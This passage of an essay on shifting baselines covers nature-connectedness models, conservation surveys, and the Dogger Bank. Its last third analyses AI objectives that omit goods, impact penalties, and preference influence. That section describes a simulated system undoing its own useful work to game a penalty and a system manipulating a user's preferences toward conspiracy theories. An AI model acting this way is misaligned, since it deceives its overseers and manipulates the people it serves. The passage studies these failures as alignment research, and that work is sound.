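Richardson also cites a 2023 review by Soga and Gaston as showing that people's relationship with nature has continued to weaken. Pritchard, Tovey and colleagues (2025), in *Catalysing transformational change through compound nature connectedness interventions*, say instead that the review found varied changes, whose size and even direction could depend on whether researchers had measured feelings, thoughts or experiences. If they are right, surveys have not established the steady decline in feelings that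 the simulation reproduces.

### A simulated tipping point

Richardson's simulation leaves out one step of the cycle, because the people in it cannot protect or destroy nature. Reintgen Kamphuisen, Joye and Bolderdijk (2025), in *An agent-based model of the extinction of experience*, included that step. They put 100 simulated people on a grid of 800 green and grey patches. Each person starts with a connectedness score between 0 and 6, averaging 4.88, and repeats four steps for 10,000 rounds:

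1. The person moves, usually at random but sometimes towards the nearest green patch. People with higher scores seek out green patches more often.
2. The person lands on a green patch, which counts as an experience of nature, or on a grey one, which does not.
3. There is a 10% chance that the score changes. On green it rises by 0.148, and on grey it falls by 0.05.
4. A person with a score above 5 who is on a grey patch may turn it green, and a person with a score of 0 who is on a green patch may turn it grey. Each person can do each of these only once.

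The researchers ran the simulation 30 times for each of six starting amounts of green space. The table shows the average results.

| Green space at the start | Connectedness at the end (0–6) | Green space at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01 | 1.8% |
| 10% | 0.03 | 7.0% |
| 15% | 0.08 | 12.7% |
| 20% | 0.46 | 18.8% |
| 25% | 4.47 | 30.0% |
| 30% | 5.61 | 36.0% |

Attachment rises from almost none to a great deal as green space increases from 20% to 25%. Reintgen Kamphuisen and colleagues report that a self-reinforcing decline sets in below 23%, while above 25% the cycle slows or reverses, and attachment and green space can increase each other.

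A rough calculation shows where the threshold comes from. If people only wandered at random and a share g of the grid were green, gains and losses would balance when

0.148 × g = 0.05 × (1 − g)

which gives a g of about 25%. Below that, people lose more on grey patches than they gain on green ones. Their scores fall, they stop looking for green patches, and the scores fall faster. The threshold therefore depends heavily on the sizes of the gain and the loss.

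The researchers had no data on how much attachment people lose when they go without nature, so they assumed a figure of 0.05. When they lowered it to 0.03, the tipping point dropped to between 10% and 12% green space. When they raised it to 0.07, even 40% was not enough to prevent the decline. The tipping point also depended on the gain. It was about 16% with a gain of 0.2 and above 40% with a gain of 0.1.

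The gain of 0.148 has a doubtful basis. It is a statistical association, from a survey in England, between how often people visited nature and how much they appreciated it, and does not measure how much one visit raises a person's score. The 10% chance of a change comes from the same survey, where neighbourhood nature accounted for 10% of the differences in appreciation. Reintgen Kamphuisen and colleagues acknowledge that using survey results this way is debatable, and they warn against reading 23–25% as a real threshold, so a district with 26% green space is not necessarily safe.

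The broader finding, that some tipping point appeared across the settings tried, is better supported than any particular percentage, but it still follows from the model's rules. In the model, people with low scores seek less nature, which lowers their scores further, and nothing else in their lives can restore their interest. Adding other influences, such as a friend who takes them fishing or a teacher who keeps frogs, might make the threshold less sharp or remove it.

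The step that the researchers added also contributes little to the results. Since each of the 100 people can create only one green patch, together they can add at most 12.5% of the grid. In the runs that started with 20% green space, people lost nearly all their attachment while the green space barely shrank. A tipping point also appeared when nobody could create or remove green patches, although people then needed more green space to avoid the decline. So the simulation mainly shows how people might stop caring about nature that is still there.

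It also has no generations, since the same 100 people stay on the grid throughout without ageing or having children. Richardson still treats the two simulations as supporting each other, because green space in his simulation fell to 16%, below the 23% threshold. This agreement means little, because the threshold could be 10% or over 40% depending on an assumed number.

### An illustration of how long attachment lasts

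A simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows what "within a few generations" depends on. Let each generation's attachment to a good be a mixture of its parents' attachment and its own experience of the good, both on a scale from 0 to 100. The share that comes from the parents is t, and the rest is 1 − t:

attachment = t × parents' attachment + (1 − t) × own experience

Suppose the first generation has an attachment of 100 and the good then vanishes. Later generations have no experience of it, so the second term is zero and attachment is multiplied by t with each generation. After n generations it is 100 × tⁿ.

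| Share from parents (t) | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 3 | Generations until it is below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 49 | 34 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 64 | 51 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 81 | 73 | 22 |

If a generation lasts 25 years, attachment falls below 10 after about a century when t is 0.5, but only after five and a half centuries when t is 0.9. People will therefore stop caring about a lost good within a few generations only if t is fairly low. The great-grandchildren of the people who knew the good have about an eighth of the original attachment if t is 0.5, and about half if t is 0.8.

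Richardson's weight of 0.80 cannot simply be used as the value of t, because he obtained it by fitting the simulation to book words and his formula has other terms. Parents and children also resemble each other partly because they share genes. Richardson cites twin studies in which heredity accounts for 46% of the differences in people's orientation to nature. An inherited liking for the outdoors could survive for centuries without anyone passing on an attachment to a particular meadow, so a strong resemblance between parents and children does not prove that t is high for a specific lost good.

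The value of t probably also varies between goods. It is probably lower among fishermen who, like most of those on the Yangtze, do not want their children to fish, and higher in a family that sings about a lost place every year. Even if t were 0.99, only 6% of the original attachment would remain after 280 generations, or about 7,000 years. Stories of the rising sea could last that long only if people corrected the losses, as Reid says Aboriginal families did by checking one another's versions. Those stories preserve knowledge, which may behave differently from attachment, but any steady loss in retelling would eventually erase them too.

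A slow loss gives different numbers from a sudden one. If the good falls to 40 and stays there, attachment with a t of 0.7 falls from 100 to 82, 69 and 61 over three generations, and eventually settles at 40. Each generation cares more about the good than its own experience would lead it to, because its parents knew something better. During this period, some people still have a reason to object.

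A high t also delays recovery. Suppose the good vanishes for three generations and then returns in full. With a t of 0.5, attachment rises from 12.5 to 56 in the next generation and 78 in the one after. With a t of 0.7, it starts higher, at 34, but reaches only 54 and then 68, because parents who never knew the good pass on their weak attachment. Richardson's projections show a similar delay. In every scenario he describes, including those with ten times as much access to nature, connectedness is still lower in 2050 than in 2020.

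## Experiments on whether lower baselines reduce protection and can be raised

A lowered baseline does practical harm only if it leads people to protect less than they otherwise would. *Shifted Baselines Reduce Willingness to Pay for Conservation* (McClenachan, Matsuura and colleagues, 2018) tested this with an online survey of 422 residents of Okinawa, in southern Japan, where coastal building has harmed the sea. The survey asked how the coral and the number, variety and size of reef fish had changed over the past ten years. Respondents counted as having perceived a decline if they said that none of these had risen and that either one had fallen significantly or two had fallen. About two-thirds of the sample met this definition.

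The researchers then ran a choice experiment. In this method, people choose repeatedly between packages with different features and prices, and researchers infer from the choices how much people value each feature. Each card showed three possible states of the sea ten years later. Two included a protected area with a fishing ban and limits on coastal building, for which the respondent would pay a monthly sum. The third had no protected area, and fish catches, coral and marine life each fell by 15%.

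The researchers worked out what people would pay for a protected area that increased catches, coral and marine life by 30% and reduced coastal development by 30%. People who had perceived a decline would pay $256.80 a year on average, compared with $102.50 for those who hadn't. Most of the gap came from the first group's greater willingness to have a protected area at all, whatever its exact results. McClenachan and colleagues suggest that loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, may explain this. People who remember a richer reef would see protection as restoring something lost rather than as a gain.

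The experiment varied the cards but not people's beliefs about the past, so the gap does not prove that noticing a decline makes people pay more. A keen diver, for example, is more likely than other people both to notice dead coral and to pay for a reserve. The researchers did not check the answers against local reef surveys, and respondents did not actually have to pay. Weighting the two averages by group size gives about $206, but the researchers' estimate for the whole sample was $164, so the amounts seem to depend on the statistical model. A stronger test would show old photographs and catch records to a random half of the respondents before they chose.

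Jones and colleagues' survey of bird knowledge in south-east England similarly found that older respondents were more likely than younger ones to see a need to protect three declining species: the house sparrow, the cuckoo and the tree pipit. Older people were also more likely to have an accurate sense of how the sparrow and the pipit were declining, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome?* (2020).

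This is weaker evidence than the Okinawa result. Older respondents had lived through more of the decline, so they might give more support than the young even if everyone remembered perfectly. They may also want more done for garden birds for reasons unrelated to memory. According to the magazine, it would be wrong to conclude that the young do not care, since they lead much of the campaigning on climate change.

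### Official targets on the Dogger Bank

The Dogger Bank is a 17,600-square-kilometre sandbank in the North Sea that spans the waters of four countries. In 2012 the Joint Nature Conservation Committee, which advises the UK government, set objectives for the British part using data from the previous ten years. In *Conservation targets in marine protected area management suffer from shifting baseline syndrome* (2017), Plumeridge and Roberts compared this baseline with two centuries of books, catch figures and evidence given to official inquiries.

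In 1840 a single boat could catch a ton of halibut there in a day. Between 2006 and 2009, recorded halibut landings from the area averaged 2.1 tonnes a year. Cod landings fell from 5,287 tonnes in 1913 to an average of 114 tonnes a year between 2006 and 2009. The objectives, however, covered the seabed and its typical species and did not mention restoring the large fish.

Some early witnesses had a motive to exaggerate. The inquiry of the 1860s began because line fishermen were complaining about trawlers, and they hoped for restrictions. Trawlermen told the same inquiry that the bank "literally swarms with haddock and plaice". By 1893 trawlermen were complaining as well. One, C. Jeffs, said that a steam trawler towing a much larger net over 300 miles of ground caught about a tenth of what he had once caught in two or three hours under sail. His account is more persuasive because he had less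 reason to blame trawling.

The direction of change is therefore hard to doubt, but the percentages are uncertain. Jones objects that unsystematic testimony cannot be compared directly with modern data. The modern landings also cover only the British part of the bank and exclude fish that foreign boats landed abroad. Plumeridge and Roberts also give two figures for the fall in cod, 98% in one place and 84% in another.

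It is also unclear whether anyone at the committee had forgotten anything, because Plumeridge and Roberts did not interview the officials. In 2011, an international steering group for the bank acknowledged that it lacked the information to define a target condition, and it relied on recent surveys instead. European law protected the site mainly as a sandbank habitat, while fish came under fisheries policy. The objectives may have omitted fish because another department was responsible for them.

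Gilchrist, Glentworth and Thornhill (2025), in *Recovering what?*, distinguish a personal from an institutional form of the syndrome in the UK's protected areas. The institutional form fits the Dogger Bank better, because rules and datasets can keep a low baseline in place whatever the staff remember. Thurstan and Klein (2016), in *Changing perceptions*, describe this process in fisheries, where managers may set targets from a short, detailed run of data and tend to distrust older records as biased or imprecise. If stocks had collapsed before the detailed run began, the target is based on the collapsed stocks. The reserve managers whom Jones, Turvey and Papworth interviewed may have shared a low baseline in the same way.

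A low official baseline did not rule out strict protection. In 2017 Plumeridge and Roberts knew of no proposal to keep trawls and dredges off any part of Dogger Bank. In 2022 the Marine Management Organisation (MMO), the regulator for English waters, decided to ban all gear towed along the seabed within the British site. The MMO had assessed the effects of fishing and concluded that its legal duties required a ban, according to its *Dogger Bank SAC Decision Document*. The baseline may matter more later, when someone has to decide whether the bank has recovered and whether the ban can end.

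### What conversation can and cannot restore

Researchers have proposed many ways to raise a baseline, but they have rarely measured what people regard as normal before and after trying one. In a 2021 review of the remedies, Jones still listed a comparison of written accounts, photographs and conversation as future work. The table shows what evidence exists for each remedy and which form of amnesia that remedy could treat.

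| Remedy | Evidence so far | Form of amnesia it could treat |
|---|---|---|
| Talk between generations | Surveys that link it to smaller gaps between age groups | Generational |
| Old logbooks, photographs and maps | Use as memory aids and in campaigns | Both |
| Lessons and museum displays | Studies of knowledge and behaviour | Mainly generational |
| Virtual reality | Studies of learning, feelings and donations | Possibly both |
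| Restored places | Individual cases | Possibly both |

Jones and colleagues recommend more conversation between generations, which can counter generational amnesia because someone still has the missing knowledge. At the invented lake described earlier, a 68-year-old who remembers seeing 6 metres down in 1975 can tell an 18-year-old, who then has a baseline from long before she was born.

Personal amnesia removes that source. If the 68-year-olds have forgotten the clear water and believe it was always cloudy, they can only tell the teenager that 2 metres is normal. More conversation would spread the mistake and make it seem better supported. The town needs evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's present memory, such as the water company's disc readings, a dated photograph or a diary. If only some of the older residents have forgotten, a neighbour with a better memory may be able to correct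 them, but they still need a record to settle who is right.

Records can also help people remember what they have forgotten. Jones cites Thurstan and colleagues, who recommend showing fishers their old logbooks. She also favours citizen science, in which members of the public count plants and animals. The volunteers become more familiar with local wildlife, and their counts can correct people's memories decades later.

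### Lessons, museums and virtual reality

Historical information is cheaper and quicker to provide than a restored ecosystem. For losses such as depleted fish stocks, which may take decades to reverse, it is almost the only option. But Soga and Gaston say in their 2024 review that its effects are often "limited and short lived". They cite research on environmental education that related children's knowledge and closeness to nature to their behaviour. This research is a reason for caution about lessons in general, but it didn't measure how long a corrected baseline lasts, since a child might keep a better idea of what a healthy river looks like and still do nothing to protect rivers.

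Marine historians have the same gap in their evidence. According to *The potential of historical ecology to aid understanding of human–ocean interactions*, nobody has yet measured how far growing knowledge of past oceans has changed what society expects of a healthy ocean. More people now write about shifting baselines, but we don't know how many fishers or officials have heard of the idea, or what they do differently as a result.

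History seems to have helped the campaign to restore the shellfish reefs that once grew along Australia's coast. *Turning a lost reef ecosystem into a national restoration program* describes how the campaigners' first research priority was to collect what was known about the reefs, past and present. They quickly published this as a report to build momentum. Old photographs and maps gave the public a story to follow, and the historical baseline showed officials what they would be repairing. The national programme went ahead, but there was no comparison campaign without the history, so it is uncertain how much the history contributed.

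Virtual reality might make the past more vivid by letting people swim through a reef as it was before industrial fishing, which restored sites cannot yet offer in most places. The studies that Soga and Gaston cite examined whether virtual reality helps people learn about climate change, affects their feelings and behaviour, or raises money for conservation. Learning and donations are easier to measure than a changed sense of what is normal, and gains in either could fade within weeks. A museum visitor can likewise learn more about cod and still judge next year's catch against last year's.

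These doubts bear on the disagreement between Pauly and Kahn about whether information can correct a baseline. The weak effects of information favour Kahn a little, but the effects would also be weak if people forgot facts they seldom use. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by repeating the information every year and checking whether people's idea of a normal catch or reef then stayed higher.

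### Restored places and family life

Soga and Gaston consider restoration the most direct remedy, because people can visit a restored place and remember it. Jones describes residents of part of rural Scotland who passionately opposed turning moorland back into woodland. A generation later, local people stopped the same wood from being felled.

This is encouraging, but it happened without anyone having to learn any history. The later residents seem to have become attached to what was there, much as earlier residents had been attached to the moor. People in Britain have also come to accept the ring-necked parakeet, an introduced bird, as part of the local wildlife. Restoration may therefore reliably raise the baseline only to the condition of the restored place, so a half-recovered wood could become the new standard.

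Soga and Gaston (2026), in *Breaking the intergenerational cycle of extinction of experience*, propose ways to keep contact with nature from declining further in each generation. They describe families in which the parents know little of nature and pass on their lack of interest, and others in which the parents know a great deal but are raising children where there is little nature left to show them.

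Families of the second kind mainly need places and occasions to experience nature, such as guided walks and restored local sites with plenty of common species. More parks may do little for the first kind, because families who feel uneasy outdoors may not use them. For these families, Soga and Gaston suggest supervised natural areas, more plants and animals in streets and school grounds, and advice to parents that time in nature is good for health. Schools, museums, botanical gardens and nature clubs could provide experiences that the parents cannot.

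These are all proposals, and the paper contains no new data. Soga and Gaston say that the large-scale and long-term effects of such measures remain poorly understood, and they ask for each one to be evaluated as it goes ahead. They cite a programme that taught Girl Scouts to save energy as evidence that children can influence their parents, but a simple habit like turning off lights may pass from child to parent more easily than an interest in wildlife. The proposals also aim at contact with nature, which is only one influence on the baseline, and a child could spend every weekend in a young wood without learning what grew there before.

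### When animals return

Recovery can create a different problem, because people may treat the depleted state as the proper one. They may not even notice the recovery. Munteanu, Sousa-Silva and colleagues, in *Species changes are being misperceived*, asked people in Germany's Black Forest how eight kinds of tree and ten kinds of bird had changed since the respondent was 18. The answers disagreed with the records in 66% of cases. People judged declines more accurately than increases, which they often missed.

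The study counted a tree as having increased if the area it covered had grown by more than 5%, a change hardly anyone could see on a walk. The threshold for birds was 20%. These strict thresholds partly explain the high error rate. The participants were also volunteers, who may have been unusually interested in the environment. Still, if people tend to miss recoveries, conservation may get less credit than it deserves.

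People do notice large animals that compete with them. Thurstan and Klein report that the return of marine mammals in some regions has started arguments about whether their numbers are abnormally high. Munteanu and colleagues add that recovering seals and sea lions have caused conflict in the United States. Sea lions in the Gulf of California show how such disputes can arise. A fisher who started work there in the 1970s has seen their numbers multiply and could easily conclude that there are too many, although Ulloa's account suggests that they were once far more common.

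Records can show whether sea lions are abnormally numerous, but a fisher who accepts the records may still think there are too many because they take his fish. The records also do not always support the case for further growth. Jones cites a study of Antarctic fur seals on South Georgia that combined hunting records with a population model and concluded that the seals were already about as numerous as before hunting began.

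Scotland has been without lynx and wolves for at least three hundred years. Whitehead and Hare (2025), in *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions*, argue that this absence has helped two exaggerated views spread. The romantic view is that the animals will reduce Scotland's large deer population, restore the land and be easy to live beside. The cynical view is that they threaten the existence of sheep farming, hunting and rural culture.

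Based on evidence from elsewhere, lynx alone would probably not reduce roe deer numbers much. Figures from two neighbouring countries show that livestock losses depend heavily on how farmers protect their animals.

| Livestock killed each year | Norway, where animals roam with little supervision | Sweden, where farmers take more precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Per wolf | 34 | 0.85 |
| Per lynx | 16 | 0.1 |

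Scottish farmers could probably keep their losses low, but they would have to pay for fences and labour that they do not need now. Their opposition is therefore partly a reasonable objection to a new cost. It also draws on old quarrels over who owns and controls the land. Whitehead and Hare drew their theory from earlier studies, newspapers and policy documents, and did not test how much of the conflict comes from a shifted baseline.

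The best support for their theory comes from Spain. In areas that had lost their wolves, most people wanted either wolves or farming to take priority over the other. Where wolves had never disappeared, residents, including shepherds, were commonly pragmatic and wanted the burdens and benefits shared fairly. Living with wolves may have taught them this, but wolves may also have survived there because people were already more tolerant.

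In January 2025 somebody illegally released four lynx in the Cairngorms National Park in the Scottish Highlands, and they were soon captured. Whitehead and Hare say that illegal releases have damaged trust between conservationists and land managers, and they recommend patient, open discussion of what any reintroduction would involve. Better historical information would probably settle little, because both sides can accept that lynx and wolves once lived in Scotland and still disagree about what would happen if they came back. Scotland has lost the practical knowledge of how to keep sheep near these animals, and shepherds from the parts of Spain that kept their wolves may be better placed than historians to supply it.

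## A formal model of a good left out of an AI objective

Every remedy for a lowered baseline needs people who want the lost good back. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of what happens to goods that an AI objective leaves out, and how people could correct the objective. The paper does not discuss shifting baselines, and its model assumes that people's values stay the same. Letting those values change in the model shows when a generation that grew up with little of a good would still ask for more of it.

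### A shared limit and a partial objective

The model describes the world as a list of attributes. More of any attribute makes people better off, but all of them draw on a shared resource, such as land, money or attention. Once people are using the whole resource, they can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum level.

Nobody can describe everything they care about to a machine, so the designers give the AI system an objective that includes only some of the attributes people value. The others are omitted goods. The system changes the world step by step, within the resource limit, to maximize the objective.

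Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that chooses which posts or videos to show people. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so they include only revenue and engagement in the objective. Welfare rises at first, then levels off and falls below its starting point. This eventual drop occurs whichever two of the four attributes the designers include.

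### Why omitted goods fall to the floor

Theorem 1 concerns a world that has stopped changing. If the amounts of all the attributes settle, every omitted good settles at its floor. The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose the world settles while some omitted good is still above its floor.
2. Lower that good slightly. This frees some of the resource and leaves the objective unchanged, because the objective gives the good no weight.
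3. Spend the freed resource on an attribute that the objective names. The objective rises, so the system had not finished after all.

The proof depends on every good competing for the same resource. Some omitted goods do not compete, like the side streets that the city's traffic system had no reason to use, and some help the objective. A system that maximises a farm's yield might keep the hedges if insects from them pollinate the crop. The model does not include either case, so it exaggerates the danger to such goods.

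A good at its floor is not always a disaster, since the floor may be tolerable. Theorem 2 gives the conditions for a disaster. Choose any level of welfare, however low. Pursuing any objective that names only some of the attributes will eventually take welfare below that level if two conditions hold:

- Moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than the chosen level. (In mathematical terms, the set of possible states that are at least that good is compact.) This tends to hold when each extra unit of an attribute adds less to welfare, or uses more of the resource, than the one before.
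- At least one omitted good can fall low enough.

Among all the possible states that meet the chosen level of welfare, one scores highest on the objective. If the floor allows, the system can score higher by taking a little more from the omitted good and using it to increase a named attribute. It therefore ends up with a score that no acceptable state can reach. This holds for any method of optimisation. If the first condition fails, however, there is at least one partial objective that a system could pursue for ever while welfare kept returning to an acceptable level.

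The second condition matters a lot in practice. A city cannot have fewer than zero quiet streets, and its residents might find zero bearable, but too little breathable air would ruin everything else.

### Four goods and a limit of 100

An example adapted from the content recommender illustrates the theorems. Welfare is the sum of four goods, A, B, C and D. None can fall below 0, and their squares can total at most 100. Each good starts at 5, so welfare starts at 20, the highest possible. The AI's objective is A + B.

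| | A and B, each | C and D, each | Objective | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Midway | 6.61 | 2.5 | 13.2 | 18.2 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first half of the decline in C and D lowers welfare by 1.8 points, and the second half lowers it by 4.1. A slow loss of this kind does the least harm early on, when the people who remember the full amount are still alive to object.

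The objective also rises by only 0.9 in the second half, while C and D together fall by 5. Stopping early would therefore prevent most of the harm. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) favour designs that limit optimisation in this way. One is the quantilizer, which selects an action from the best few per cent instead of always taking the best.

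They also report that Neth, in a 2026 review, found the work on the 2021 model insightful but objected that it considers only objectives that leave attributes out entirely. An objective could give some weight to everything people value and still be too simple.

Cross and colleagues found that such objectives can be catastrophic too. In one of their examples, an AI system sets two switches at a railway junction, which gives four possible outcomes. Its objective matches human values for three of them but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains collide. An objective that names every good can therefore still be unsafe. Their results show that catastrophic objectives can pass a test of similarity to human values, but they don't show how often training would produce one.

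### Regular correction

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main remedy is for people to look at the world at regular intervals and change the objective. At each check, they name the attributes they care about most in the present state of the world. The measure of this is sensitivity, which is how much welfare changes when one attribute changes, per unit of resource it uses:

sensitivity = (change in welfare per unit of the attribute) ÷ (change in resource use per unit of the attribute)

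In the example, each extra unit of any good adds 1 to welfare, and a small increase in a good at level s raises the sum of squares by 2s times the increase. The good's sensitivity is therefore 1/(2s). Every good starts with a sensitivity of 0.1. Midway, C has a sensitivity of 0.2 and A has 0.076, so moving a little of the resource from A to C gains more than twice as much welfare as it loses. People whose values have not changed will name C and D, and the system will start to restore them.

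They then have to keep checking, because a system that pursued only C and D would eventually reduce A and B to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated correction improves welfare under three further conditions. First, the system must not waste resources. A wasteful system could destroy much of an omitted good for a trivial gain, and the only safe response would be to switch it off at once. Second, the system must change the world slowly relative to how often people check. Third, people must remain able to change the objective or stop the system.

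The remedy also assumes that people can tell which attributes they now care about most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the limits of human rationality to future work.

This requirement implies that, in the model, generational amnesia alone does not stop people from correcting the objective and restoring a good. Someone with fixed values who has never heard that C used to be 5 will still want more of it at 2.5, because the drop has doubled C's sensitivity.

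Amnesia can still do harm in two ways the model leaves out. People cannot name a good they have never heard of, and many young Yangtze fishers had never heard of the paddlefish. People may also think the present level is the highest possible, and so not ask for more. If neither happens, the outcome depends on whether growing up with little of a good changes how much people value it.

### If people value what they grew up with

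The following extension is an invented illustration and is not part of the 2021 model. Suppose that people who grew up with C at level s value it at only a fraction of its true worth:

fraction = (s/5)^k

The number k measures how strongly people's values adapt to what they have. If k is 0, their values do not adapt. If k is 1, people who grew up with half as much of the good place half as much value on each unit. The same rule applies to D. No study has measured k for any good.

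The table shows what a generation that grew up with C at 2.5 would ask for.

| k | Fraction of true worth | Sensitivity of C | Sensitivity of A | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.20 | 0.076 | More C |
| 1 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.076 | More C |
| 1.4 | 38% | 0.076 | 0.076 | No change |
| 2 | 25% | 0.05 | 0.076 | More A |

Correction works while k is below about 1.4. Above that, the procedure still works as designed and nobody is deceived, but people sincerely report that they care most about A and B, so the objective stays the same and C keeps falling.

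The effect can build up over generations. Suppose each generation sets all four goods at the levels it thinks best, and its children grow up with the result.

| Level of C | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First generation grows up with | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| First generation chooses | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Its children choose | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Its grandchildren choose | 4.3 | 0.2 |

When k is 1, the good mostly recovers within three generations, even though everyone in the first generation undervalued it. When k is 2, it almost disappears in the same time, and each generation prefers its own choice to what it grew up with.

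The break-even value of k also depends on how far the good has fallen. It is about 1.7 when C is at 4 and about 1.2 when C is at 1. If k were 1.5, people would ask for more C when it is at 4 but not when it is at 2.5, so a check could succeed early in the decline but would fail later.

These figures depend on the form of the rule. If growing up with plenty of A and B also made people value them more, by the same formula, the break-even value would be exactly 1. If parents passed on part of their own attachment, as in the earlier calculation of how long attachment lasts, values would adapt more slowly than the formula implies. Using the phrase "true worth" also assumes that the first generation's values are correct, which is open to dispute.

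### Holding omitted goods constant

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a system that must leave every omitted good unchanged. Any gain in the objective then raises welfare, provided the objective correctly values the attributes it includes. This protection does not depend on later generations' values, because nobody has to ask for it again.

The rule preserves whatever exists when it takes effect. If designers apply it at the start of the example, C and D stay at 5. If they apply it midway, C and D stay at 2.5, and welfare never rises above 18.2. The official objectives for the Dogger Bank had the same weakness.

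Combining the two remedies works better. At each check, people name only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the system holds all the others constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to the best possible state by people's own judgement. If that judgement has adapted, the combined method instead leads to the levels in the table above, where C nearly disappears when k is 2.

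The practical difficulty is that a system cannot hold a good constant if nobody has told it that the good exists. Researchers have therefore tried to discourage large changes of every kind. The system receives

reward for the task − β × (distance between the present state and a comparison state)

where β sets how heavily change counts against it. This is an impact penalty. Its designers usually call the comparison state a "baseline", and the choice of that state decides which losses count.

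### Three comparison states

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three choices in small simulated worlds made of squares.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when people switched the system on. In one test, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, while the system only has to reach another square. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so with two of the three distance measures the system took the dish off the belt to prevent it. Penalizing departures from the starting state can therefore make a system block harmless changes that other people make. *Low impact agency* (2023) dismisses the starting state for the same reason, because "this level of stagnation does not seem desirable".

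The second choice is the world as it would be now if the system had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the system is no longer penalized when that happens. But in another test, the system earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell. The vase would have broken without the system, so an intact vase counted as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the system collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

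At every step, the third choice compares the actual world with the world as it would be if the system had done nothing instead of its latest action. This removed the incentive to put the vase back, and it performed well in both tests when Krakovna and colleagues measured distance by how many other states the system could still reach.

Resetting creates a problem much like a shifting baseline. If the system puts a vase on a belt and the vase breaks several steps later, the broken vase is by then part of the comparison state. Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by projecting the future effects of each action when the system takes it. The solution depends on the quality of the projection. Their experiments gave the system a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing, but no one has such a model of a city over fifty years.

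| Comparison state | Fault in the tests or examples | What it means for a slowly declining good |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Discourages harmless changes by others | Keeps counting the whole loss since the start |
| World without the system's actions | Can reward undoing useful work | Counts the loss only if someone can estimate what would have happened |
| State reset at each step | Can miss delayed effects | Counts each small loss once, with no later pressure to restore the good |

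Small losses can also go unpenalized if designers ignore changes below a threshold. Suppose a traffic system reduces the quiet in a street by 0.5% a year, and its penalty ignores changes of less than 1%. If the baseline is reset every year, the system never incurs a penalty, although half the quiet is gone after about 140 years. Measured against the starting state, the loss would exceed the threshold in the third year.

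Doing nothing is not always safe either. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of a system driving a car on a motorway, where inaction would probably cause a crash. They also argue that undoing an effect is sometimes desirable, as when a robot that opened the front door to go shopping closes it behind itself. No existing comparison state allows desirable undoing while preventing the harmful kind.

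Their more basic objection is that a penalty on change treats improvements and losses alike unless somebody specifies which changes matter. Specifying this requires a notion of value, which the designers lacked when they left the good out. Penalties therefore work best as a temporary way to limit losses nobody has thought of, and less well as a substitute for finding out what people value.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight on the impact penalty with one that adjusts as the system runs, and gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. The method also lets designers score impact in almost any way, but a good that none of the scores reflects would presumably still go unprotected.

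### Whose preferences should count

The 2021 model has only one set of values, so it can't be used to decide what an AI system should do when a later generation wants something different. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models people's preferences as part of the world that the system can change. The same event can have several scores, depending on which version of a person's preferences is used to judge it.

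In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He does not want to see them, so the first exposure scores −100. But it makes him like them, so each later exposure scores +100. A system that maximises Bob's total satisfaction, judged by his preferences at each moment, will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. A system that follows his initial preferences will leave him alone. But if he had started as a believer, it would keep him one, even if he later changed his mind.

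Carroll and colleagues compared eight such rules and found that each either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. The last column of the table shows four of them applied to the worked example, midway through the decline with k = 2.

| Preferences that the system follows | Main fault | Effect on C |
|---|---|---|
| Those people had at the start | Can lock in old values | Restores it |
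| Those people have at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy | Lets it fall further |
| Those people would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their values | Restores it, if anyone can work out what they would have wanted |
| All of them, acting only if none prefers inaction | Often allows no action at all | Leaves it at 2.5 |

The effect of the last rule, like that of the starting-state penalty, depends on when people adopt it. If designers had applied it at the start, it would have prevented the decline, because the first generation would have objected. If they apply it midway, it prevents the recovery, because the new generation objects to giving up some of A and B.

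Carroll and colleagues also reached the conclusion of the k = 2 case by another route. They note that asking people again at regular intervals may not help, because a person whose preferences the system has locked in may repeat them. In their framework, this can happen because the system gains from changing people. A system whose objective omits a good needs no such incentive, because it uses up the good for other reasons and people's values may then adapt to the shortage.

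Shortening the period over which a system plans can remove some incentives to change people, but it is not a general safeguard. It can encourage clickbait, because the resulting loss of trust appears only later. It also would not prevent values from changing as a side effect.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that influence on preferences is unavoidable and that designers should set limits on it. One proposed limit, reflective endorsement, requires that people looking back with their final preferences approve of how things went. This would catch a system that left people with regrets. But a generation that never valued C would approve of losing it, so the system would pass the test in the case where correction fails. Kanwal and Tran also want people's values to be "epistemically grounded", and requiring people to know what they have lost might close part of the gap.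 Their framework is an untested sketch.

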